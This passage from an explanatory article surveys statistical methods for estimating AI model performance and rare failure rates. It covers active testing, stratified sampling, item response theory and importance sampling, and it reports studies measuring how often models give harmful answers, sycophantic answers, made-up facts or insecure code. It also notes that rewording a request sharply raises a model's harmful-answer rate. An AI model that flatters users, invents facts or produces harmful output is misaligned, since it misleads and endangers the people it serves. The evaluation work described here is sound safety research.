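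Any average of the a_m with constants chosen in advance is also unbiased. A simple average works, but it gives too much weight to early draws. For 500 uniform draws from a pool of 1,000, the first item would have a weight of 1.50 and the last 0.50, although they were equally likely to enter the sample. LURE instead multiplies each a_m by

c_m = N(N − M) / [(N − m)(N − m + 1)],

which grows with m and makes the average weight 1 at every step. These constants contain M, so the proof requires a budget fixed in advance. An evaluator who stops as soon as the score looks good loses the guarantee.

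Farquhar and colleagues suggest a defensive mixture to guarantee coverage under any selection rule. With a small probability, the sampler draws uniformly from the remaining items, and otherwise it follows the rule.

### Active testing on language models

Early versions of active testing retrained the surrogate after each new label, which is impractical for large language models. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) instead give the surrogate a few labelled examples in its prompt and leave it unchanged after that, so it needs to process each item in the pool only once.

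They tested the 7-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, an older family of models from Meta, each with and without labelled examples in the prompt. The main experiments used four text classification datasets, covering the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), the sentiment of financial news, whether a sentence is subjective or objective, and whether it contains hate speech. The pools held 2,200 to 10,000 items. For budgets of up to 400 labels, the median reduction in squared error was 32% compared with random sampling. Random sampling would need about 47% more labels to achieve the same reduction, because its squared error is roughly inversely proportional to sample size. The typical error, before squaring, falls by only about 18%.

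The results vary greatly with the model and the dataset. The table shows active testing's squared error after 200 labels divided by that of random sampling, so values below 1 favour active testing. All the tested models were given examples in their prompts. The table also includes MMLU, a harder multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and a surrogate from another family, Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters.

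| Dataset | 7B model tested, 70B surrogate | 70B model tested, 7B surrogate | 70B model tested, 70B surrogate | 70B model tested, Gemma surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial news | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Film reviews | 0.75 | 0.84 | 2.26 | 1.00 |
| Subjectivity | 0.34 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Hate speech | 0.62 | 1.18 | 1.05 | 0.93 |
| MMLU | 0.46 | 1.31 | 1.12 | 0.93 |

Small surrogates can work for a much larger model. On financial news, the 7B surrogate nearly halved the squared error for the 70B model. But active testing did worse than random sampling in six of the 15 combinations with the 70B model. Evaluators usually most want to test the strongest model, which is also the hardest to find a good surrogate for.

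Results were worst on film reviews, where the surrogate and the tested model were the same model with the same prompt. The surrogate's expected loss therefore measured only the model's own uncertainty, and it was low for items the model got wrong with high confidence. Those items were unlikely to be selected but had large weights when they were, so a few of them dominated the estimate. After 400 labels, the squared error was 3.4 times that of random sampling.

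Many of these apparent mistakes were errors in the dataset. Berrada and colleagues removed 136 sentences for which the tested model gave the recorded label a probability below 5%, and the problem disappeared. They found that 67% of those labels were wrong. The experiment explains the failure, but removing such sentences would be risky as a general remedy, because it discards items on which the model did badly, and a third of these labels were correct.

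The 7B surrogate's failure on the subjectivity dataset had a different cause. Its expected losses had a correlation of −0.03 with the 70B model's actual losses, so they were nearly useless for choosing items. On MMLU, the same surrogate was right only 42% of the time. Berrada and colleagues say that when active testing fails in such cases, its results stay close to those of random sampling, but a squared error 31% higher is noticeably worse.

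They also tried to run the tested model on fewer items. If the surrogate's uncertainty determines the probabilities, the tested model has to answer only the items drawn. This still worked well with the 7B surrogate and the 70B model. In another experiment, where all the labels were already available, drawing items according to the surrogate's actual loss beat random sampling on three of the four main datasets and roughly matched it on financial news.

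Another method averages the surrogate's expected losses over the whole pool, without weights. *Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022) developed it partly because badly chosen probabilities early in a run can leave LURE with large weights that persist and increase its variance. But any error in the surrogate goes directly into the score. If the surrogate is never updated, new labels don't change the estimate, and Berrada and colleagues found this version much less accurate than LURE in most of their comparisons.

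### Estimating the error from a single run

Experimenters can repeat active testing hundreds of times and compare the results with the true average, but an evaluator normally runs it once and has to estimate the error from that run. Berrada and colleagues do this with the bootstrap, a standard method that treats the sample as if it were the population. They draw M values with replacement from the M weighted losses, average them, and repeat this 1,000 times. The variance of the 1,000 averages estimates LURE's squared error.

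They checked this against the actual squared error over 100 runs. Their 95% intervals contained it 88% of the time overall and about 94% of the time in most cases with at least 100 labels. The method has no theoretical guarantee because it treats the draws as independent, although each depends on the earlier ones. It also cannot detect a large loss on an item outside the sample. Berrada and colleagues keep every item's probability at or above about a tenth of the uniform probability. This limits the weights to about 10, but the logarithmic loss has no upper limit.

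### Stratified sampling for written answers

All of those tasks have a short list of possible answers, so the surrogate can assign a probability to each. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried two adaptations of LURE for tasks in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. One measured the surrogate's uncertainty about each word fragment, and the other measured its uncertainty about the meaning of the answer. Neither beat random sampling on any of four benchmarks. The researchers attribute this to the weights, which become very large when the surrogate is confident about an item that is difficult for the tested model.

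Their own method sorts the items into groups and samples at random within each group. The surrogate answers every question ten times. Questions on which all ten answers agree form one group, and the rest form four groups of equal size according to how much the answers vary. The number of labels for each group approximates the Neyman allocation, which is proportional to the group's size times the standard deviation of its results. Since that standard deviation is unknown before testing, they replace it with

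√(p(1 − p)) + 0.75,

where p is the average share of the ten answers that agree with the most common one. The resulting stratified estimate is unbiased however poor the surrogate is, as long as every group gets at least one label.

The square root is never more than 0.5, so the formula lies between 0.75 and 1.25. Apart from rounding, the method samples no group more than 1.67 times as densely as another, whereas the weights in active testing can differ by a factor of ten or more. This narrow range probably explains much of the method's reliability and why its gains are moderate.

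| Benchmark | Surrogate and tested model | Labels with random sampling | Labels for the same error with the new method | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | Qwen 3.5, 4B and 9B | 200 | 144 | 28.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen 3.5, 2B and 4B | 340 | 266 | 21.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond | GPT-5.4 Nano and GPT-5.4 | 30 | 22 | 26.7% |
| MMBench | Qwen 3-VL, 2B and 4B | 80 | 68 | 15.0% |

The average saving is 22.9%. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, the saving is eight questions, which may still be worthwhile if each question needs several experts.

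Liu and colleagues also compared ways of dividing the labels among the groups on MMLU-Redux. The average squared error was 91.4% of random sampling's with allocation in proportion to group size, 83.7% with their approximation to the Neyman allocation, and 82.8% with the true Neyman allocation, which requires knowing the tested model's results. A better allocation could therefore reduce the error only slightly further, and larger savings would need groups that separate the model's successes from its failures more cleanly. The method so far applies only to tasks where a program can extract a definite final answer.

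### Adding a prediction-based correction

Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, keep LURE's weights but apply them to quantities that vary less. A cheap predictor, the proxy, guesses the label of every item in the pool. This gives each item a proxy loss ℓ̃, the loss the tested model would have if the guess were right. The evaluator then replaces each actual loss ℓ with

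ℓ − λ(ℓ̃ − average proxy loss).

The term in brackets averages to zero over the pool, so the replacement leaves the pool's mean unchanged. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the proxy is useless. Doubly robust estimators use predictions in the same way, but here the weights are exact, so errors in the predictions cannot cause bias.

The variance depends on the correlation ρ between the LURE estimates of the loss and of the correction. For a given set of selection probabilities, the correction multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ² at the best λ. If both estimates vary equally, λ = 1 cuts the variance to a fifth when ρ is 0.9 but multiplies it by 1.4 when ρ is 0.3. Setting λ = ½ is safer because it multiplies the variance by 0.95 when ρ is 0.3. An evaluator can also estimate λ from the labels as they arrive, which introduces a small bias that disappears as the sample grows.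 The method also changes the selection probabilities to favour items on which the corrected loss is likely to be far from zero.

The experiments used images and tables of numerical data, with 500 labels and 1,000 runs for each setting. The table gives the median squared error relative to random sampling for one dataset of each kind.

| Method | Metabolic pathways (KEGG) | Images (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|
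| LURE | 0.034 | 1.9 |
| With correction, λ = 1 | 0.010 | 0.13 |
| With correction, λ = ½ | 0.027 | 0.08 |
| With correction, estimated λ | 0.012 | 0.09 |

On the images, the surrogate predicted the losses poorly, and LURE alone did worse than random sampling. The correction helped because the proxy accounted for part of the loss, so the weights magnified only the remainder. An earlier method, active statistical inference, did about as well as the corrected estimate on CIFAR-10. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder image set, the corrected estimate with λ = 1 was about as good as random sampling.

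Ashouritaklimi and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the errors of LURE and of the corrected estimate approach a normal distribution as the number of labels grows. This proof provides the theoretical basis that the bootstrap lacks. On CIFAR-10, their nominal 90% intervals contained the true average in 89% to 90% of runs with the correction but in 68% with LURE alone. They did not test language models, for which good proxies may be harder to find.

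### Choosing informative items without probabilities

Many methods for shortening benchmarks simply pick the most informative items and attach no probabilities to them. Several rely on item response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring exams. A common version gives each item a difficulty b and a discrimination a, and each model an ability θ. The probability of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

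An item with high discrimination separates models whose ability is just above its difficulty from those just below it. Its information about a model's ability is a²P(1 − P), where a is the item's discrimination and P is the model's probability of success. For a given discrimination, this is highest when P is 1/2, so an item that the model will almost certainly pass or fail provides very little information. Doubling the discrimination of an item with P = 1/2 makes it four times as informative.

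In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) estimate each item's difficulty and discrimination from the results of 102 language models. To test a new model, they repeatedly choose the unused item with the most information at the model's current estimated ability, then update the estimate. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies the same rule to safety benchmarks.

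This rule is deterministic. At each step one item has a selection probability of 1 and the others have 0, so no weights could turn the sample into an unbiased estimate of the full benchmark's score. The raw share of correct answers is also of little use, because strong models get hard items and weak models get easy ones. The result is an ability estimate, and its accuracy depends on how well the fitted curves describe the new model.

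Hofmann and colleagues instead tested how well a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another that tests similar skills, using successive training checkpoints of six models. When their method selected 10 items per benchmark, the two ranks differed by 10.1 places on average, compared with 20.0 for Anchor Points, which picks representative items from clusters. With 100 items, the difference was 8.7 places, compared with 9.8 for tinyBenchmarks, which also uses item response theory. The scores also fluctuated much less from one checkpoint to the next. This stability may matter more than an unbiased score to someone monitoring a training run.

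### How well small subsets rank models

An average correlation between rankings doesn't show how often a subset identifies the better of two models, which matters to a developer choosing between them. In *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) therefore measured the smallest difference in full-benchmark accuracy at which a subset ranks two models correctly at least 80% of the time. They compared random sampling with four other selection methods, using public results for 366 models on MMLU and 470 on the other benchmarks.

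With 10 items, no method could reliably rank models less than 3 points apart on MMLU, 3.5 points on MMLU-Pro or 6.5 points on GPQA. Most methods needed much larger differences. On MMLU, tinyBenchmarks needed 12.5 points and random sampling needed 20. By about 250 items, careful selection had largely lost its advantage, and every method could distinguish models about 2 points apart on the three larger benchmarks.

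Competing models are often closer than that. Among 32 instruction-tuned models with 8 billion parameters, 51% of pairs differed by at most 5 points on MMLU-Pro, too little for any subset of 25 items to rank them reliably. With 1,000 items, most methods still could not reliably rank the 21% of pairs within 2 points of each other.

A subset can be better for ranking models than for estimating their scores. With 100 items from MMLU-Pro, Anchor Points gave less accurate scores than random sampling but could distinguish models whose scores were closer together. This happens because, as in the vaccine surveys, an error shared by all the models cancels when one compares them. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) isolates this shared error, which arises when a subset happens to be easier or harder than the full benchmark. It finds that random subsets often perform well but results vary considerably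 from one draw to another.

Yauney and colleagues divided their models at random into those used to select items and those used to test the selection, so the two groups were alike. Evaluating a new frontier model is harder because it is likely to be better than all the earlier ones. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) imitates this situation by fitting each method on models from the bottom 50% or 70% and testing it on the top 30%. With a tenth of the items from seven datasets, the average score on a plain random sample beat every structured method except augmented inverse probability weighting, a doubly robust method, on two measures of accuracy and two of ranking. The 95% confidence intervals for that method and random sampling overlapped on all four measures.

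The other methods rely on patterns in the earlier models' results, such as which items they tend to pass or fail together. When a stronger model doesn't follow those patterns, the predictions are wrong, and nothing in the method corrects them. In active testing or stratified sampling, an outdated surrogate can increase the variance, but the recorded probabilities keep the estimate unbiased.

### From the full benchmark to deployment

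Measured against deployed use, the error of all these estimates has two parts:

(estimate − benchmark average) + (benchmark average − deployment average).

The methods reduce only the first part, because the recorded probabilities cover how items were sampled from the benchmark, not how they got into it.

For example, when 300 items are drawn at random from a large version of the equal-thirds benchmark, the raw score has a standard deviation of 2.8 points and a bias of 25.8 points. Sampling variance makes up only about 1% of the expected squared error, so even a perfect method of selecting items would hardly improve the estimate of the deployment rate.

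Yauney and colleagues checked their subsets against items not used in the selection, and subsets chosen from a whole benchmark ranked models almost as well on these. But the new items came from the other half of the same benchmark. Neither this check nor Hofmann and colleagues' comparison between pairs of benchmarks involves deployed requests.

An evaluator who knows the target weights can include them in active testing. The proof that LURE is unbiased works for any fixed number attached to each item, so the evaluator can multiply each loss by the item's weight before averaging and set the selection probabilities to suit the weighted losses. The result would estimate the deployment average, but like any other weighted score, it would depend on coverage and accurate weights. If the pool is instead a random sample of logged requests, no target weights are needed, and active testing reduces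 the number of requests that experts have to label.

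## Experiments that estimate rare failures

A few hundred well-chosen items are enough to estimate a success rate of 80% or 90%, but they will usually include no example of a failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers. A model that gives a million answers a day would produce about 100 such failures in that time. Importance sampling can reduce the number of tests needed for failures this rare by much more than active testing does for common ones, provided the proposal produces the right failures.

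### What direct sampling costs

If a failure has probability μ, its rate in n direct draws has a standard deviation of √(μ(1 − μ)/n). Dividing by μ gives the relative error:

√((1 − μ)/(nμ)) ≈ 1/√(nμ).

This gives Owen's rule that a relative error of 10% requires about 100/μ samples, which would produce about 100 failures. For a one-in-10,000 failure, that means a million samples. With 10,000 samples, the relative error is 100%, and there is a 37% chance of seeing no failures.

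A count of zero gives only an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate were above about 3/n, a sample of n would contain at least one failure more than 95% of the time. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a safety evaluation in which the behaviour under test never occurred in 2,800 runs, which is compatible with a rate of up to about one in 900. Comparing two models is harder still. If a fix cuts a failure rate from one in 10,000 to one in 20,000, each model needs about 240,000 samples for the expected difference to be twice its standard error.

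Importance sampling can reduce these numbers in proportion to how often the proposal fails, but only if it fails in the same ways as the target. Let g be the share of the proposal's draws that are failures, and let p_A and q_A be the target and the proposal restricted to failures. The plain estimator's relative variance is then

(1/n) · [(1 + χ²(p_A‖q_A))/g − 1].

If half of the proposal's draws are failures, and different failures occur in the same proportions as under the target distribution, the bracketed term equals 1. In that case, 100 samples give a relative error of 10% for any μ.

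Importance sampling can need more samples than direct sampling if the proposal rarely produces the target's most common failure. Suppose the target fails once in 10,000 answers, and 90% of its failures take one form and 10% another. The proposal fails half the time, but nearly always in the second form, and produces the first only once in 100,000 answers. Importance sampling then needs about eight million samples to estimate the target's failure rate with a relative error of 10%, eight times as many as direct sampling. If only 1,000 samples are drawn, there is a 99% chance that they miss the first form. If they do, the estimate is about ten times too low, but its estimated relative error is only 3%.

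### Weighting a model's harmful answers

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed query. They sample answers from a proposal, a version of the model that is more prone to give harmful answers, and weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the proposal. They use the plain weighted estimator, and anyone with full access to both models can compute the weights exactly.

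The main test used 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of requests that a model should refuse. The requests included none of the usual tricks for getting around safeguards. A separate model judged the answers. Angell and colleagues first sampled 10,000 answers to each request directly from five models and compared them with the single answer each model gives when it always picks the most likely next token.

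| Model | Requests with a harmful likeliest-token answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column is the share of requests that get at least one harmful answer, not the share of answers that are harmful. A request with a one-in-10,000 chance of a harmful answer has a 63% chance of counting. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would likewise flag at least one answer for 63% of requests. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. Their weighted and direct estimates use the same judge, so the two can agree even when the judge is wrong.

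To ensure coverage, evaluators can mix the target into the proposal at each token. If the target's share of the mixture is α, no token's ratio can exceed 1/α. An answer's weight is the product of its token ratios, so with α = ½ and 100 tokens, the limit on the weight is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. The limit is only 2 with a defensive mixture that picks one of the two models at random to write each whole answer. Evaluators can also draw part of each answer from the target alone. Those tokens have a ratio of 1 and add nothing to the spread of the weights.

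A proposal that is more prone to harm produces more harmful answers, but those answers may be less like the target's. Angell and colleagues therefore choose the candidate proposal that minimises an estimate of D(p_A‖q), the quantity that sets the sample size in Chatterjee and Diaconis's rare-event theorem. They estimate it from a pilot sample covering a tenth of the requests, then use a single proposal for all requests. On every model, the chosen proposal had the lowest squared error of the candidates they compared. But the estimate reflects only the harmful answers that appear in the pilot, so minimising it may select a proposal that misses the others.

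For most requests, the estimate from 1,000 weighted answers was close to the estimate from 10,000 direct answers. Angell and colleagues report that weighting generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match direct sampling. They also tested two milder faults, sycophancy and made-up facts, using 20 leading but harmless questions for each. Weighting was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer fault.

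For some requests, the weighted and direct estimates differed widely, and at low rates it is hard to know which was wrong. One harmful answer in a direct sample of 10,000 is compatible with any rate from about 2.5 in a million to 5.6 in 10,000. The comparison also left out requests for which the direct sample contained no harmful answer. If the true rate is one in 100,000, about 10% of direct samples contain a harmful answer, and these all put the rate at one in 10,000 or higher. Compared with those samples, a correct weighted estimate would appear at least ten times too low.

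The smallest estimates are too small to check directly. For one request, the weighted estimate of the probability that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer was 5 × 10⁻¹². At that rate, observing ten harmful answers would take about two trillion samples. The estimate may be accurate, or it may be too low because the sample missed the harmful answers Phi-4 would give most often.

Rewording a request changed the estimates much more than sampling error would. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests. For one request, Llama 3.1 8B's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in eight million with the original wording to 28% with the most harmful paraphrase. Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates such differences, but direct sampling confirmed the pattern. In a test of 100 requests, with 100 answers sampled for each, Llama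 3.1 8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the originals and 61% of the worst paraphrases.

An accurate rate for one wording can therefore be a very poor estimate of the rate over deployed requests. If users used all 26 wordings of that request equally often, and the other 25 were practically safe, the average rate would be about 1.1%. Exact weights for the answers do not correct this error, because they adjust only the distribution of answers to a given query, not the mix of queries.

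Angell and colleagues also use the estimates to predict the worst case among new queries. If a share F of queries have a risk no higher than τ, the probability that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is 1 − Fⁿ. When 1% of queries exceed the threshold, 100 new queries have a 63% chance of including one. The predictions were accurate when the researchers estimated F from 30% of the paraphrases and tested it on the rest. However, they split the paraphrases at random, so both parts had the same distribution. The distributions of a test set and deployed use may differ.

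### Rare outputs over specified inputs

The earlier *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) randomized the inputs instead. The model always outputs its most likely next token, and the study estimated the probability that a random input makes it output a particular rare token. Wu and Hilton specified eight input distributions exactly, so they could use the probability of any input to compute weights. Such probabilities are rarely available for real users' requests.

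The rare outputs had probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could run the model about 65,000 times. With that many runs, direct sampling has a 52% chance of missing even a one-in-100,000 output. To get reference values, Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion random inputs through small models with one, two or four layers. A one-in-a-billion output would appear about four times on average in that many runs, so the estimate of its probability would have a relative error of nearly 50%.

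In one comparison, importance sampling did better than activation extrapolation at estimating how often a model produces a rare output. Importance sampling used proposals that favour inputs likely to produce that output. Activation extrapolation runs the model on random inputs, fits a distribution to the model's internal values and calculates how often that distribution would produce the rare output.

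Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, find a weakness in that result. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often found no suitable input and returned exactly zero. Wu and Hilton's main error measure is infinite for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known true probabilities, which an evaluator would not have for a real model.

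Parulekar and Liu propose an error measure that stays finite at zero and lets the user set how much more underestimates count than overestimates. This weighting changed the ranking of the activation-based methods. When underestimates and overestimates counted about equally, Parulekar and Liu's own method had the lowest error on two of the three models and tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more, Wu and Hilton's extrapolation method did better because it tends to overestimate. Wu and Hilton's original measure, for example, penalizes an estimate ten times too low 4.8 times as much as one ten times too high.

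Parulekar and Liu's method estimates the probability of a rare output in stages. A probability of one in a billion, for example, can be written as the product of nine conditional probabilities of one in ten, each of which is easy to estimate. At each stage, the method keeps the simulated internal states closest to producing the output and generates new ones near them. These states come from a fitted distribution instead of real inputs, so a poor fit biases the estimate. The researchers attribute some of their largest underestimates to poor fit.

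*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies importance sampling to benchmarks that the best models have nearly solved. It treats the choice of problem as the random draw and repeatedly adjusts the proposal distribution towards problems the model is likely to fail. For a model with 99.999% accuracy, direct sampling would need about 10 million draws to estimate the failure rate with a relative error of 10%.

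### Extrapolating from less safe variants

Reichherzer and colleagues do not need the proposal to produce the target's own failures. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model, to write secure code and wanted to know how often it still wrote insecure code. In their main example, the model must compare two secret codes without the running time revealing anything about them. Two thousand attempts typically produced no failure, and measuring the failure rates before and after fine-tuning took a few hundred thousand attempts.

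Their method uses variants of the model, numbered by a parameter α, that fail more often as α increases. The fine-tuned model is at α = −1 and the original at α = 0. The researchers measure the failure rate P(α) at one variant where failures are common, then extend a straight line in log P(α) back to the fine-tuned and original models. An unlabelled scan of the variants helps them choose a variant before the curve flattens, as it must when the failure rate approaches 100%.

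A single sample gives both the height and the slope of this line. The failure rate is the sum of p_α(y) over all failing answers y, and differentiating its logarithm gives

d log P(α)/dα = Σ [p_α(y)/P(α)] · d log p_α(y)/dα.

The factor in square brackets is the probability of answer y among failures. The slope is therefore the average rate at which the log probability of each sampled failure changes with α. The researchers can compute this rate from the model's token probabilities.

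Extrapolation replaces the weights with a straight line. A weighted estimate is unbiased whatever the shape of log P(α), as long as the proposal covers the target's failures. An extrapolated estimate can be accurate even if the sample lacks the target's usual failures, but it depends on log P(α) staying straight all the way to the target. In the main example, the measured variant is at α = 4.5, so the line must extend 5.5 units to reach the fine-tuned model. Over that distance, an error of 0.2 in the slope changes the estimate by a factor of 3, and a constant curvature of 0.1 changes it by a factor of 4.5.

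Reichherzer and colleagues estimated 41 failure rates by extrapolation, using about 1,000 labelled answers for each measured variant. In 37 cases, the estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count. On short expressions, where failures take a single form, the median error was a factor of 1.36. Weighted estimates with a proposal chosen by Angell and colleagues' criterion had a median error of a factor of 1.19 but needed about four times as many labels.

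The two approaches differed more on whole functions, which can fail in several ways. The table gives six of the 12 results. "Overlap" is the share of failures in the direct sample whose exact program also appeared among the measured variant's failures. A ratio of 1 means the estimate equals the direct count. Both estimates come from the same sample.

| Failure rate by direct count | Overlap | Extrapolated estimate ÷ direct count | Weighted estimate ÷ direct count |
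|---|---|---|---|
| 12 in 100,000 | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 10 in 100,000 | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 8 in 100,000 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 390 in 100,000 | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 9 in 100,000 | 94% | 1.86 | 0.80 |
| 19 in 100,000 | 97% | 1.88 | 1.08 |

In the first row, the weighted estimate is nearly 80 times too low. Its whole 95% interval, from 0.008 to 0.020 times the direct count, is also far below that count, because resampling the answers cannot add failures that are missing from the sample. When overlap is high, weighting is usually the more accurate method.

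The failures in the second and third rows were of an unexpected kind. The fine-tuned model used the safe function for reading a file, as intended, but did not handle an error that a malicious file would trigger. The code therefore failed the benchmark's security test, although the unhandled error did not show that the code was unsafe. Fine-tuning had apparently removed the original fault and left a different one, which the less safe variants seldom produced.

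A proposal can also be too failure-prone. Another experiment used a proposal three units further from the target. The median error was still a factor of 1.33, but one estimate was 283 times too low. Its sample was missing an answer that had supplied 99.1% of the corresponding estimate when the proposal was one unit closer to the target.

Since the two estimates can fail for different reasons, Reichherzer and colleagues report the extrapolated one and use the weighted one as a check. A large gap between them shows that at least one is wrong, but both could miss in the same direction, as they do in the third row. The evidence so far comes from one model writing short pieces of code. All 41 cases had at least five failures in the direct sample, so the method remains untested on the rarer failures for which evaluators would need it most.

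### Waymo's two-stage sample

Waymo, which operates self-driving cars, uses importance sampling to estimate how often new driving software would cause a particular kind of event. In Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Intervals for Rate Estimation with Importance Sampling in Autonomous Vehicle Evaluation*, the running example is a car that makes traffic congestion worse. Testing each version on the road would take too long, so Waymo simulates the new software in situations from earlier drives:

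1. Starting from a log that may cover tens of millions of miles, Waymo samples short segments, favouring those that a machine-learning model considers likely to produce an event.
2. It simulates the new software on these segments, and a program picks out possible events.
3. It samples some of the possible events for human review, again favouring the likelier ones. The reviewers decide whether each event is genuine and whether the simulation was realistic.

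An independent random draw decides whether each segment or possible event enters the sample, and Waymo records the probability. If segment i has probability s_i of entering the simulation and h_i of then going to review, its overall inclusion probability is s_i·h_i. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the number of events per million miles is

(1/m) Σ 1/(s_i·h_i),

where the sum runs over the confirmed events and m is the number of logged miles in millions. A confirmed event with a 10% chance of simulation and a 20% chance of review has a weight of 50, since on average only one in 50 such events would reach the reviewers.

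The software's developer chooses the proposal here, but the theory of importance sampling still applies because the probabilities are recorded. As in active testing, poor selection models make the estimate more variable without biasing it. Coverage depends on the program in step 2 catching every genuine event, which Chen and colleagues assume it does. If it missed some, the estimate would be too low on average, and no amount of human review would correct it. The recorded probabilities also cannot correct for reviewers' errors, or for differences between the roads and traffic in the logged drives and those where the new software will be used.

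### Confidence intervals from a few weighted events

The usual confidence interval assumes that the estimate is roughly normally distributed, which is a poor approximation when the estimate depends on a few events with very unequal weights. A common alternative is the Poisson bootstrap. It multiplies each observed weight by a random count with a mean of 1, adds up the results, repeats this many times and takes the middle 90% of the totals as the interval. But this uses only the events in the sample, so if there are none, the interval runs from zero to zero.

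Chen and colleagues propose an exponential bootstrap. Suppose events arrive at random, on average one per unit of time, during a period of unknown length λ. If n events arrived, λ lies between the arrival times of event n and event n + 1. The gaps between arrivals are exponentially distributed with mean 1, so the sum of n gaps drawn from this distribution gives a lower limit for λ, and the sum of n + 1 gives an upper limit.

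With unequal weights, the method multiplies each gap by the weight of its event. The extra gap in the upper limit belongs to an event that is not in the sample, so the evaluator has to choose that event's weight, which Chen and colleagues call the "next weight". If all the weights equal w, the 90% intervals for the total are as follows.

| Confirmed events | Poisson bootstrap | Exponential bootstrap |
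|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 3.0w |
| 1 | 0 to 3w | 0.05w to 4.7w |
| 10 | 5w to 15w | 5.4w to 17.0w |

With equal weights, the exponential bootstrap gives the standard exact interval for a count. Its upper limit for zero events is 3.0w, which is equivalent to the 3/n limit from direct sampling.

The largest possible weight would be a safe choice for the next weight, but it is often so large that the interval becomes useless. Chen and colleagues instead use the largest observed weight or an estimate of the typical (root mean square) weight of a genuine event, whichever is higher. To calculate that estimate, they assume that a possible event's inclusion probability π is proportional to r^γ, where r is the probability that the event is genuine.

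Setting γ = ½ gives the lowest variance for a given amount of human review. The variance depends on the sum of r/π and the workload on the sum of π, so the best π is proportional to √r, by the same argument as in Neyman allocation. Chen and colleagues call sampling with a higher γ "greedy" because it concentrates on the events most likely to be genuine. It finds more genuine events, but any unlikely event that turns out to be genuine has a very large weight.

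The intervals were tested on simulated data with about a million possible events, of which 1,000 were genuine. Reviewers saw up to 5% of the possible events, and each setting was repeated 10,000 times. A 90% interval should miss the true rate 10% of the time. When reviewers saw very few events, the Poisson bootstrap missed it almost every time. The exponential bootstrap missed it in about 10% of runs or fewer in most settings, but its intervals were wider.

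The exponential bootstrap was less reliable under greedy sampling. At γ = 0.9, it missed too often for some small amounts of review, even when the evaluator knew γ. If the evaluator wrongly assumed γ = ½ and reviewers saw between about 0.06% and 0.2% of the possible events, the bootstrap missed in more than 35% of runs. In another test with very greedy sampling, no method was reliable until reviewers saw a much larger share of the events.

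The paper also reports a real case, without naming the type of event. Reviewers confirmed 38 events in category A, with weights between 1 and 20, and a single event in category B, with a weight of 385. The weights add up to 231 for category A and 615 for both categories. (The paper's table gives 385 as the combined estimate, but that is the weight of the category B event alone.) These are the 90% intervals, on a scale that hides the actual rates:

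| Method | Category A | Both categories |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson bootstrap | 149 to 323 | 171 to 1,372 |
| Extension of an older gamma method | 148 to 468 | 141 to 2,035 |
| Exponential bootstrap | 149 to 472 | 226 to 2,060 |

With the older method, adding the category B event reduces the lower limit from 148 to 141, although the combined rate cannot be lower than the rate for category A alone. The method fits a single curve to the mean and variance of the total, and one very large weight widens the curve in both directions. Chen and colleagues prove that neither bootstrap can produce this contradiction.

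The category B event accounts for 63% of the combined estimate but had a one-in-385 chance of reaching the reviewers. Without it, the combined estimate would have been 231, with an upper limit of 472 from the exponential bootstrap. For this case, γ was estimated from Waymo's earlier data as 0.9, and reviewers saw less than 1% of the possible events. In the simulations, the exponential bootstrap was least reliable when sampling was similarly greedy and few events were reviewed, so even an upper limit of 2,060 may be too low.

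## Comparing test sets with deployed use

A developer with logs of real conversations can check how well a test set predicted a model's behaviour by running the same graders on the model's test answers before release and on its answers in deployment. OpenAI researchers did this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. It is probably the most direct published comparison between a representative sample and a deliberately difficult one.

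### OpenAI's simulated deployments

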